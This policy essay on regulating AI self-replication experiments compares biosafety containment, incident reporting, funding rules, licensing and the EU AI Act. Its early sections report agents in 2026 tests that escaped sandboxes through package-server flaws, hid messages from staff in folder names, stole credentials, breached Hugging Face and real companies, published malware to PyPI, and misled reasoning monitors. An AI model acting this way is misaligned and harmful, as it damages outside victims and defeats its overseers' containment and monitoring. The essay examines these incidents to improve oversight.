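Whoever approves an experiment has to assume that the containment described in the plan will work. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each discovered that agents they were testing had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. All three were measuring hacking ability, not replication. But an experiment in which an agent breaks into machines and copies itself needs much the same isolation, so its containment could fail in the same ways.

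### Rooms and networks

Laboratories contain microbes with rooms, airflow and protective equipment. The NIH and CDC manual, which the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* calls the overarching US guidance, describes four levels, roughly as follows:

| Level | Room | Airflow | Protective equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary laboratory with a door and a sink | Nothing special | Coat, with gloves and eye protection as needed |
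| 2 | Restricted access | Nothing special | Gloves and eye protection; a ventilated cabinet for work that may splash or create airborne droplets |
| 3 | Two sets of self-closing doors | Air flows inward and does not recirculate to other rooms | A cabinet for all open work with the microbe; respirators if needed |
| 4 | Separate building or sealed zone | Dedicated supply and exhaust, with filters | Sealed cabinets, or full suits with their own air supply |

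Most of these barriers work even if the researchers have misjudged the microbe. For example, air still flows into a level 3 lab if a virus turns out to be more transmissible than they expected.

An AI agent also needs barriers that hold regardless of what it does, but an agent with administrator rights can switch off the firewall and delete the logs on the machine it runs on. Guan and colleagues therefore enforced the Toronto worm's network limits in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines from outside them. They also used launch attestation, which generally means checking that a system is in an approved state before it starts. In principle, an agent could take over every test machine without gaining any control over the barrier. Unlike a microbe, though, an agent may search for flaws in the barrier itself.

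### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products to see the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes without a direct internet connection, but they were connected indirectly through Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's network that they could use to install software packages. Artifactory fetched the packages from public sources and stored copies.

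In its August technical report, OpenAI describes how agents crossed that bridge on 8 July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. One agent found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could find them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

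Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the breach on 16 July but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. The following day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

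There had been several earlier warnings:

- **By 26 May:** Agents in other research runs reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around then, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The on-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took that copy of the program offline and blocked the flaws it knew about.
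- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. Agents were on the internet again a day later, through a different flaw.

The staff who responded on 5 July repaired the damage they could see. But agents had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory since May, using it as a message board, and the leaders of the incident response did not yet understand how much this mattered. On 8 July, agents rebuilt the board by hiding messages in folder names. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available, so it may have learned to look for them.

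The agents also left key material from the earlier attack in Artifactory's storage. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found it and used it to regain administrator access. Resetting the test machines between runs is therefore not enough if agents can write to a service that later runs will use. In a replication experiment, an agent could leave a password on such a service for copies that the researchers believe are starting afresh.

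### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environment.

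Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It had found three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to break into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it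 concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic initially considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, since Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence after its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly behaved as before until the evidence was unambiguous, and the researchers concluded that it had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue. When they replayed the research model's run, that model usually kept attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

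The September analysis also included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed it because it left out a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

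### Faulty set-ups and real escapes

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a different kind of failure. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access to download tools for a hacking challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, they used it for a total of 19 actions outside the task. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

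| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended access | Software packages through an internal server | None | Open internet |
| How agents reached outsiders | Exploited unknown flaws in the server | Used a connection left open by mistake | Misused the access AISI had allowed |
| First known activity in the incident | 8 July | January | 25 July |
| How staff noticed | Security alert on 19 July, then matching credentials | Searches of old transcripts in July and August | Alert on 28 July about data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network |

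Only OpenAI's agents escaped in the strict sense of defeating a barrier that was in place. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point. The difference matters for prevention because someone at Anthropic or Irregular could have found the open connection by trying to load a web page from inside the test environment. The same check at OpenAI would have found no direct connection, so it would not have prevented the escape.

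But OpenAI's set-up was also at fault. Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential, and OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the program. It has since removed Artifactory from that research environment. If a replication experiment keeps weights or security advisories on an internal server, that server must not be able to fetch anything from outside, or agents could use it to reach outside systems too.

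The incidents show that an agent can cause a serious breach even when escape is not its goal, because the solution to its task seems to lie outside its containment. Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself out or pursued a goal other than the assigned one, and the OpenAI agents were also trying to solve their test. An agent told to replicate as widely as possible would have a stronger reason to look outside. The incidents do not show that any model would try to spread if left alone.

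Such failures can also be so rare that a long series of tests misses them. The July search found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, it would take roughly 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. That estimate is rough, because the tests varied and the attacks clustered in a few of them. Still, it is far more than the 15 runs of the Toronto worm.

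### Anthrax and bird flu in 2014

Two accidents at the CDC in Atlanta resemble Anthropic's more than OpenAI's, because people believed something dangerous was safe. In June 2014, staff in a high-containment laboratory treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical to kill them. They checked a sample after 24 hours, saw no growth, and sent material to laboratories with lower containment. Eight days after the treatment, someone noticed bacteria growing on a test plate left in the incubator. The CDC first estimated that about 75 employees might have been exposed. None fell ill, and the CDC later concluded in a review that exposure to live bacteria was extremely unlikely.

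The other accident began earlier that year, when a CDC influenza laboratory contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to a poultry laboratory run by the Department of Agriculture. The recipients became suspicious when their chickens died. They told the CDC laboratory on 23 May, but the CDC's senior leaders did not find out until early July. The virus stayed in high containment, and nobody was infected.

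The anthrax accident came to light partly by luck, and in the H5N1 case a warning took weeks to reach the people in charge. At OpenAI, the warning signs in May and June also did not reach them promptly. In each organisation somebody already knew that something had gone wrong, so better barriers would not have solved this problem.

### What select-agent reports reveal

Laboratories with listed pathogens have to contact the Federal Select Agent Program immediately when they discover a theft, loss or release. The program's *Report of Theft, Loss, or Release of Select Agents and Toxins* defines a release as either an exposure at work or an escape beyond the primary containment barriers. A laboratory must therefore report an exposure even if the worker stays healthy.

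Officials received 83 reports between February 2003 and the end of 2006, or about 21 a year, according to USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents* (2007). For 2015, SEJ's *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents* gives 199 incidents in which workers might have been exposed, with no illnesses and no lost agents. The two figures count slightly different things, and much of the increase may come from better reporting. A rise in reports after a new rule is usually a good sign. Reports also help people estimate risk, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did for influenza research.

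The programme also misses a lot. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) finds that its list covers known pathogens but not new ones that researchers might engineer, which could be the most dangerous. An AI rule based on a list of named models would similarly have missed the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Laboratories also can't report the loss of material they have forgotten. In July 2014, government scientists found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus, and no one had reported them missing.

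For years the public saw little of this information. The law had required annual reports to Congress since 2002, but the Federal Select Agent Program released its first public annual report only on 30 June 2016 (CDC, *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released*, 2016). Even after that, the activist group Judicial Watch used a records request to obtain the programme's *Report to Congress* (2021) on incidents in 2020.

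### What a reporting rule needs

California, New York and Illinois require frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that these laws may not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions until it has investigated, and Arnold and Llerena point out that a report is meant to start that investigation.

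A rule for replication experiments should therefore cover near misses. A near miss could be any event in which a barrier failed or was missing, even if no one outside was harmed. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' internet access in May and their takeover of Artifactory in July. Anthropic would have had to report the open connection even if Claude had never used it.

The definition should leave out attempts that a barrier stopped. Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked more than 20,000 agent actions in August 2026, and individual reports on all of them would make the important ones hard to find. A monthly total would be enough, though the committee that approved an experiment should be told about any serious escape attempt.

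The reporting deadline should run from the first evidence that a barrier has failed. If it runs from the day the organisation understands what happened, slow investigators get more time. A short notice within 24 hours would be reasonable, with a full account perhaps a month later. Early accounts are often wrong. OpenAI (2026) first described the main model as "pre-release" and a week later explained that it had never intended to release the model, and Anthropic did not revise its view of Claude's behaviour until September. Arnold and Llerena also favour a brief notice first when a full report would interfere with stopping the damage.

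Reports should go to an outside body with the technical staff to understand them. If that body received reports from several organisations, it could also connect them. Hugging Face knew that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it, while OpenAI knew that its agents had recently taken over an internal server. Someone with both facts on 16 July might have asked OpenAI whether its agents were behind the attack, several days before OpenAI found the answer itself. Owners of affected systems need to be told directly and immediately, because they may need to change passwords.

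People will report fewer incidents if doing so mainly brings them trouble. Arnold and Llerena note that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet, and they suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports. In the United States, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files within ten days. An AI scheme could do the same for honest mistakes, but it shouldn't protect an organisation that hides a breach or ignores repeated warnings.

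Employees need protection too, including when they raise concerns above their managers. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to such an incident. An engineer with a similar concern should have a way to report it before an incident occurs.

The recipient should publish yearly totals of incidents along with the number of experiments and the conditions in which they ran, because otherwise the organisations that look hardest for problems would seem the most dangerous. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 acted outside the task in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates are about 4,900 and 670 times the rate in Anthropic's July search. But AISI had left the internet open, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve legitimately.

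### Proposals for a register

The idea of a register predates these incidents. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed that Congress set up a voluntary national hub to collect reports of AI failures, accidents and security breaches. METR (2026) already keeps a list of incidents in which agents misbehaved. The list draws on companies' published model reports, incidents they disclose privately to METR, and METR's own tests.

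The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR also proposed that companies track such incidents and that independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Companies already do some of this. OpenAI brought in METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information.

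These investigations all depend on the company's consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents and compel companies to hand over documents and testify. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. In Tech Policy Press, the advocacy group Public Citizen has asked Congress to consider making incident reports mandatory.

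A voluntary register would be quicker to set up and could start with near misses, which companies may be more willing to share if they aren't named. But it would miss incidents at organisations that choose not to report, and there may be several of these. Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, believes that other companies have had similar incidents and not disclosed them, Common Dreams reports. Some of those companies may not know about theirs, since Anthropic found its own only because it searched after a competitor's announcement.

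## Funding conditions, legal duties and enforcement

Rules on review, containment and incident reporting need a penalty for those who ignore them. In US pathogen research, the penalty has nearly always been the loss of federal funding, but most groups that run AI replication experiments get their funding elsewhere.

### How a funding condition works

A funding condition is a requirement that an institution accepts when it takes a grant. It states what the researchers must do or avoid, and the funder can stop paying if someone breaks it. The funder can set and enforce the condition without a new law or a court conviction. If the institution pays a partner to do part of the work, the partner takes on the same duties and the institution is responsible for the partner's compliance.

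The July 2026 policy increases the financial risk of lying in the declarations that investigators and institutions must sign. By 16 January 2027, agencies are supposed to require institutions to confirm in every life-science award that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That word comes from the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly lies to obtain federal money can owe three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each claim. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, so a technician who knows a declaration is false has a financial reason to report it. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) advises institutions to document the scientific basis for every classification.

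The U.S. Government may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the employer, so a single false declaration could cost a whole university its federal life-science money for up to five years. A simple formula shows why a university would take this seriously:

expected penalty = chance of detection × size of penalty

If a university receives $100 million a year in federal life-science funding, a five-year ban on that funding costs it $500 million. Even with a 1% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $5 million, which is more than many single projects bring in. For an institution with no federal funding, the expected penalty is close to zero. Officials may also hesitate to impose very large penalties, such as cutting off a medical school when most of its researchers have done nothing wrong.

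### The EcoHealth Alliance case

The case of EcoHealth Alliance shows how slowly officials may discover a possible breach. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) sets out the government's side in detail. The grant began like this:

- **May 2014:** NIH's infectious-disease institute awards EcoHealth a five-year grant to study bat coronaviruses. The Wuhan Institute of Virology does part of the work.
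- **May 2016:** After reading a progress report, the institute asks whether the research falls under the 2014 funding pause. EcoHealth replies that its hybrid viruses are very unlikely to be dangerous, and offers to stop if any grows beyond set limits.
- **July 2016:** The institute accepts this answer and sets the limit at ten times the growth of the parent strain. It adds the limit to the grant terms in November.
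- **May 2017:** The next award notice leaves out the limit by mistake.
- **June 2018:** The limit returns in a weaker form. EcoHealth must notify the institute immediately, but the new wording no longer tells it to stop.

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due on 30 September 2019. It arrived on 3 August 2021, and NIH found that one experiment in it might have exceeded the limit. EcoHealth replied that it had already reported that experiment in April 2018. NIH's experts thought the two reports probably described different experiments.

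The original laboratory notebooks could have settled the question, but they were in Wuhan. NIH asked for them in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth forwarded the requests but never received the notebooks. Its contract with the Wuhan institute lacked a required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records.

EcoHealth blamed the late report on being locked out of NIH's online system. NIH's logs recorded no lockout and showed that EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days during that period. NIH had renewed the grant in July 2019 without waiting for the fifth-year results. It was also slow to follow up on the late report, and the first reminder in HHS's account dates from mid-2021. In January 2023, HHS's inspector general found that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively.

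The penalties came later still. NIH ended the Wuhan institute's part of the grant in August 2022, and in September 2023 HHS barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. HHS suspended EcoHealth on 15 May 2024, two weeks after a critical report by congressional staff. In January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five years, counted from the suspension, so the ban runs until 14 May 2029, according to HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025). The disputed experiment had taken place by May 2019, nearly five years before the suspension.

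HHS based the ban on poor oversight, missing records and misleading statements, and did not find that the grant had caused the Covid pandemic. But officials looked so closely because of suspicion about the pandemic. In April 2020, NIH told EcoHealth that it was reviewing allegations against the Wuhan institute, and five days later it terminated the grant. It reinstated the grant in July but suspended all work under it. NIH could therefore act within days when it wanted to, but it took years to act on the growth limit because only the researchers could see whether a virus had exceeded it.

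An AI funder could avoid part of this problem by requiring, in the grant, that the test network automatically send the reviewer copies of the logs from a replication experiment. The funder should also secure access to every partner's records before it pays, since it has little influence over a foreign laboratory afterwards.

### A pause and two missed deadlines

A government can also withhold money from a whole field. From October 2014 to December 2017, the White House paused new funding for work that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals.

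The pause took effect immediately, but NIH had to decide which projects it covered. In EcoHealth's case, NIH relied largely on the grantee's own prediction. Critics therefore say that NIH kept funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan throughout the pause, according to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025). NIH held that the work did not meet the definition.

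The executive order of May 2025 ran into similar trouble. The White House missed a deadline in early August for new rules on synthetic DNA and another on 2 September for the gain-of-function policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who briefly advised NIH on the drafts, saw no practical reason for the delay. He said the internal disputes were mostly about how much the public could see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

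Almost none of the 40 projects that NIH suspended in the meantime involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, accuses NIH's virology staff of failing to report the dangerous projects they funded. The list is consistent with his accusation but doesn't prove it, since the staff may have interpreted a vague definition differently. Either way, people who have spent years building a research field are a poor choice to decide alone which of its projects must stop.

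### Research without federal money

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) lists five federal mechanisms for overseeing biological research, of which only the Federal Select Agent Program applies to people who take no federal money. The 2026 policy narrows this gap slightly. An institution with any federal life-science funding must now look for dangerous gain-of-function research that it funds from other sources, and report it to its main federal funder once a year.

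A company with no federal funding receives only "strong encouragement" to follow equivalent procedures, and a warning that not following them may affect its chances of federal money later. The U.S. Government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research by US organisations. The Risky Research Review Act, one of the 2025 bills to create an independent board, would not extend oversight to privately funded research because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the board would review only federal funding.

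### What the Select Agent Program adds

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold listed pathogens, regardless of who funds them. Before a laboratory can register, inspectors visit it and the FBI checks its staff. The laboratory needs plans to prevent theft and infection and to respond to accidents. It must renew its registration every three years, and inspectors may arrive unannounced in between. Someone who knowingly keeps a listed pathogen without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

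Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the programme has probably reduced risk. By 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, officials had suspended or revoked about ten organisations' registrations. By late 2021 they had also prevented about ten experiments in a restricted category, which includes making a listed agent resistant to drugs. Some applicants apparently never passed the first inspection.

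These figures show that officials use their powers, but not how many accidents the programme has prevented, because there is no comparable group of unregulated laboratories. The assessment also relies partly on interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked on the programme. They knew it well but had some reason to think favourably of it.

Canada's broader scheme requires a licence for all potentially dangerous pathogen research, including work on newly engineered pathogens that appear on no list. Applicants must assess the risks of their plans and explain how they will control them, and listed pathogens are subject to stricter rules. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer this combination, though they warn that experts may disagree widely about the risk of a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

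### Who paid for the replication experiments

A US funding condition modelled on the 2026 policy would have missed most of the main replication experiments:

| Group | Main source of money | Would a US federal funding condition reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | Chinese public university | No |
| UK AISI | British government | No |
| University of Toronto | Canadian public university | Only through a US grant |
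| Palisade Research | Donations to a US nonprofit | Only if it took federal grants |
| METR | Donations to a US nonprofit | Only if it took federal grants |
| Anthropic | Customers and investors | Only through a federal contract or grant |

The table is organized by institution, although a single paper may draw on several grants. The condition would have applied to some related work. Researchers at MIT, which receives a lot of federal money, trained a model to write its own training data. Under a rule like the one in the 2026 policy, MIT would have to report such work if it fell into a covered category, even if a private donor had paid for it.

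Other funders could set the same terms. The British government could instruct AISI to follow them, and Canadian research agencies could attach them to university grants. Foundations could act fastest, because they need no legislation and can change their terms in the next round of grants. For a nonprofit such as Palisade, a donor's requirement that an outside specialist approve any tier 3 experiment would probably matter more than any federal grant rule.

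Governments also buy AI services, so they could require suppliers to follow a containment standard in all their replication experiments. For a large AI company, this would be the nearest equivalent to a funding condition. But a company could decline the contract, and a government that badly needed the company's models might waive the requirement.

### Licences for models or for experiments

A direct copy of the Select Agent Program would list dangerous models and license everyone who held them. This could work for unreleased weights, which only a few companies have and already have strong reasons to guard. It would fail for open-weight models such as Qwen, which anyone can download. Officials would have to find and register thousands of people who had no reason to think they were doing anything unusual.

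It would be better to license the experiment, as Canada does for pathogens. An organisation would need a licence to let an agent break into machines and copy itself, or modify itself as it spread (tiers 3 and 4 in the scheme above). It would not need one to download a model or copy it between its own computers. Inspectors could check the organisation's network and emergency shutdown, then license a year of experiments within stated limits.

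Only a few groups have published experiments of this kind, so the inspectorate could start small. It would still have to hire people who can judge whether an agent could escape from a virtual machine. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that most select-agent inspectors were technically competent, but that governments have struggled to hire AI experts.

Licensing might also drive out the independent groups that are most willing to publish unfavorable findings about AI companies' models. Anthropic can afford a compliance department, but Palisade might drop an experiment if it faced a large fee or a six-month wait. A low fee, a firm deadline for licensing decisions and an exemption for lower-tier work would reduce this risk. Without them, a licensing scheme could leave the public more dependent on what companies choose to disclose.

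### Access to models and rented computers

AI companies can impose conditions on customers who use their models over the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit the malicious use of their models for hacking and can close accounts. They could also require researchers to show that a reviewer had approved an experiment before giving them a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. Such conditions would have applied to Palisade's Claude and GPT agents. The company providing the model could have stopped the attacking agent by cutting off its access, but it could not have stopped the copies, which ran on Qwen.

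Companies also have a conflict of interest, because Palisade's results may embarrass those whose models it tests. A company should not be able to refuse access merely because it dislikes a study. An outside reviewer's approval could help with this too, if companies agreed to accept it unless they had a specific security concern.

Cloud companies control the rented machines on which many experiments run, including those used in Palisade's chain through four countries. A provider could ask for an approved containment plan, limit which addresses the machines could contact, and shut them all down if an agent left the agreed network. Identity checks would also hinder a real replicator, since AISI found that models struggled with the checks many companies require.

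But a provider sees less than a laboratory inspector. It knows which machines a customer rents and how much data leaves them, but usually not the agent's instructions. A worm copying a model may look to the provider much like an engineer installing one. Strict checks could also push researchers to less careful providers or to their own hardware, where nobody else could shut down an experiment.

### The EU AI Act

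The European Union's AI Act is the most powerful law that might apply to these experiments. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks that developers of the most advanced systems should consider. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks from their models, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate violations or impose fines until 2 August 2026, Tech Policy Press reported. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also interview a company's staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026). A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how developers must give access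 to their models and how the Commission chooses outside experts, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. On 9 October, the Commission convened its scientific panel to discuss self-improving AI systems and incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

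OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily provided documents about the incidents in which their agents hacked outside organisations, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office's first requests to developers included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that a formal investigation of both companies could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

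### The research exemption

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers what happened, because it contains two exemptions for research, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes. One is for models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other is for any research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service.

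The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before they reach the market. That seems to exclude the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A legal commentary on 虎嗅网 calls this a structural gap, since it is unclear whether the duties to test and secure a model apply to one that stays inside the company.

One counter-argument, made in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), is that the scientific exemption covers only models that serve no other purpose. A prototype that also writes a company's software would then lose that protection. People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as evidence that the companies had assessed risks badly during internal research. This seems more promising, because both companies sell other models in Europe and so already have duties to assess risk. But the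 Commission would still have to connect a failed test of an unreleased model with the duties for the released ones.

The second exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned tests of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape hardly fits it, even though the agents did reach the real world.

Even a broad reading would leave out most replication experiments, because these duties fall on whoever supplies the model. Palisade tested Claude but does not supply it, and Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.2, which is another developer's model. A university in Paris that repeated the Toronto experiment with a public model would not be the supplier either, and could also rely on the research exemptions. The Commission may therefore establish that AI companies must contain their own prototypes and still have no authority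 over researchers who build worms from other people's models.

### American and Chinese rules

Some US states have moved closer to regulating development. California's safety law counts the computing power used to retrain a model toward the size at which the law applies, and Illinois names development as an activity that can trigger duties, according to 虎嗅网. However, the main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model. The laws cover earlier work indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

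These laws are aimed at companies that build the largest models, so they would cover Anthropic and OpenAI but not a nonprofit or university that downloaded a small model. At the federal level, the voluntary White House accord has a similar scope.

In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published a framework warning that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The framework is advisory and does not require researchers to seek approval for an experiment. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. Fudan University's researchers only tested models, so those rules would not have applied to them.

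According to the commentary on 虎嗅网, regulators are likely to eventually treat a company that is still training or testing a model as a "quasi-provider", with duties to monitor the model's reasoning, isolate its network and report incidents. The commentary recommends that Chinese companies adopt these practices now. The practices would help with companies' own models, but a rule for replication experiments would also have to cover people who only use models developed by others.

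### A small team with its own computer

Suppose three researchers download Qwen3.6-27B, the small model that replicated in Palisade's tests. They buy the one graphics processor it needs and connect it to a few old computers in an office. They have no grant that a funder could withdraw and no account that an AI or cloud company could close. The EU's duties for model developers do not apply to them either, because they did not develop the model. Some open-weight licences forbid malware, but developers can't see how people use downloaded copies.

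Ordinary computer-crime law still applies. In the United States, it is a crime to intentionally access someone else's computer without permission, so the team could not lawfully aim its agent at a stranger's server. But this law does not require a secure test network, and if the agent escapes by accident, a prosecutor may struggle to prove intent. The victims could sue for damages if they can trace the attack and the researchers can pay. They may also prefer not to sue. Hugging Face, for example, did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI responsible and instead worked with it to repair the damage.

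A licensing law would bind this team, but officials would probably learn about an unlicensed experiment only from a colleague, a publication or an accident. The Select Agent Program has an easier task because laboratories usually get dangerous microbes from other laboratories, and the programme regulates those transfers. The laboratories it oversees also need specialised rooms and equipment. Officials cannot tell what a graphics processor is for by looking at the hardware, because many companies buy the same kind for ordinary work.

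Still, many researchers would follow a clear law even if officials rarely caught anyone, as the Toronto team's voluntary consultations suggest. Scientists who hope to publish their results also can't easily hide how they got them. A short form and quick, free advice on containment would do more good for these researchers than a large fine. No research rule will stop someone who wants to release a worm. Protection against that person depends on the owners of the machines the worm could reach, who can install patches, close open ports and watch for intruders.

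## What to publish, withhold or share with vetted researchers

What other researchers have published partly determines how easily a small team with its own computer could build a worm. Biologists have argued over how much to publish about dangerous pathogens since 2011, when two teams wanted to publish how they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets.

### The H5N1 papers

Ron Fouchier described his team's results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team submitted its own paper to *Nature*. As a funder of both projects, the US government asked NSABB to read the manuscripts before publication.

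In December, the board unanimously asked the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members thought a pandemic caused by such a virus could do so much harm that even a small chance of misuse outweighed the benefits of full publication. The board could only advise, but the journals were willing to cooperate if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, for example to recognise dangerous mutations in samples from birds. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting a year.

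Nobody found a workable way to share the details. Someone would have had to decide which flu scientists qualified, hold the data and take responsibility for any leak. Freedom-of-information law could have forced the US government to release documents it held. Export controls exempt openly published research but might have applied to results shared only with selected foreigners. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks also expected to see what others learned from the virus samples they had supplied. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February, 22 experts concluded that nobody could set up a sharing system quickly, and favoured full publication after a delay.

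The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance, and that international cooperation on flu depended on sharing information. Fouchier had also made clear that the ferrets infected with his virus through the air had not died. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted an export licence for it.

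In the second vote, a third of the members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, so the result doesn't show that the board's original fears were foolish. The members also had to choose between publishing it in full and sharing it with almost no one, because the compromise they had all supported in December was no longer available.

### The horsepox paper

David Evans told a WHO committee in November 2016 that his team had built horsepox virus from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The press reported this the following July, before any journal had accepted the paper. Two journals rejected it. Editors at one, *Science*, told Evans that the paper offered too little new biology to justify the administrative burden of a dual-use review.

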